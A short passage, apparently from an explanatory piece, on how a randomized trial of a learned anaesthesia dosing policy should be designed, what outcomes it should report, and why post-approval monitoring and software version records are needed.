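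A randomized trial should then compare the policy with a conventional closed loop that uses the same monitor, target and limits. If investigators compared it only with manual dosing, they might credit learning with a benefit that any automatic controller would provide. Besides time in range, they should report low blood pressure, awareness, manual overrides, and how often and how long the safety layer intervened. The trial would still be too small to rule out rare harm, so hospitals would have to keep collecting data after approval, as Japan requires for AsisTIVA. They would also need to record the software version used for each patient.
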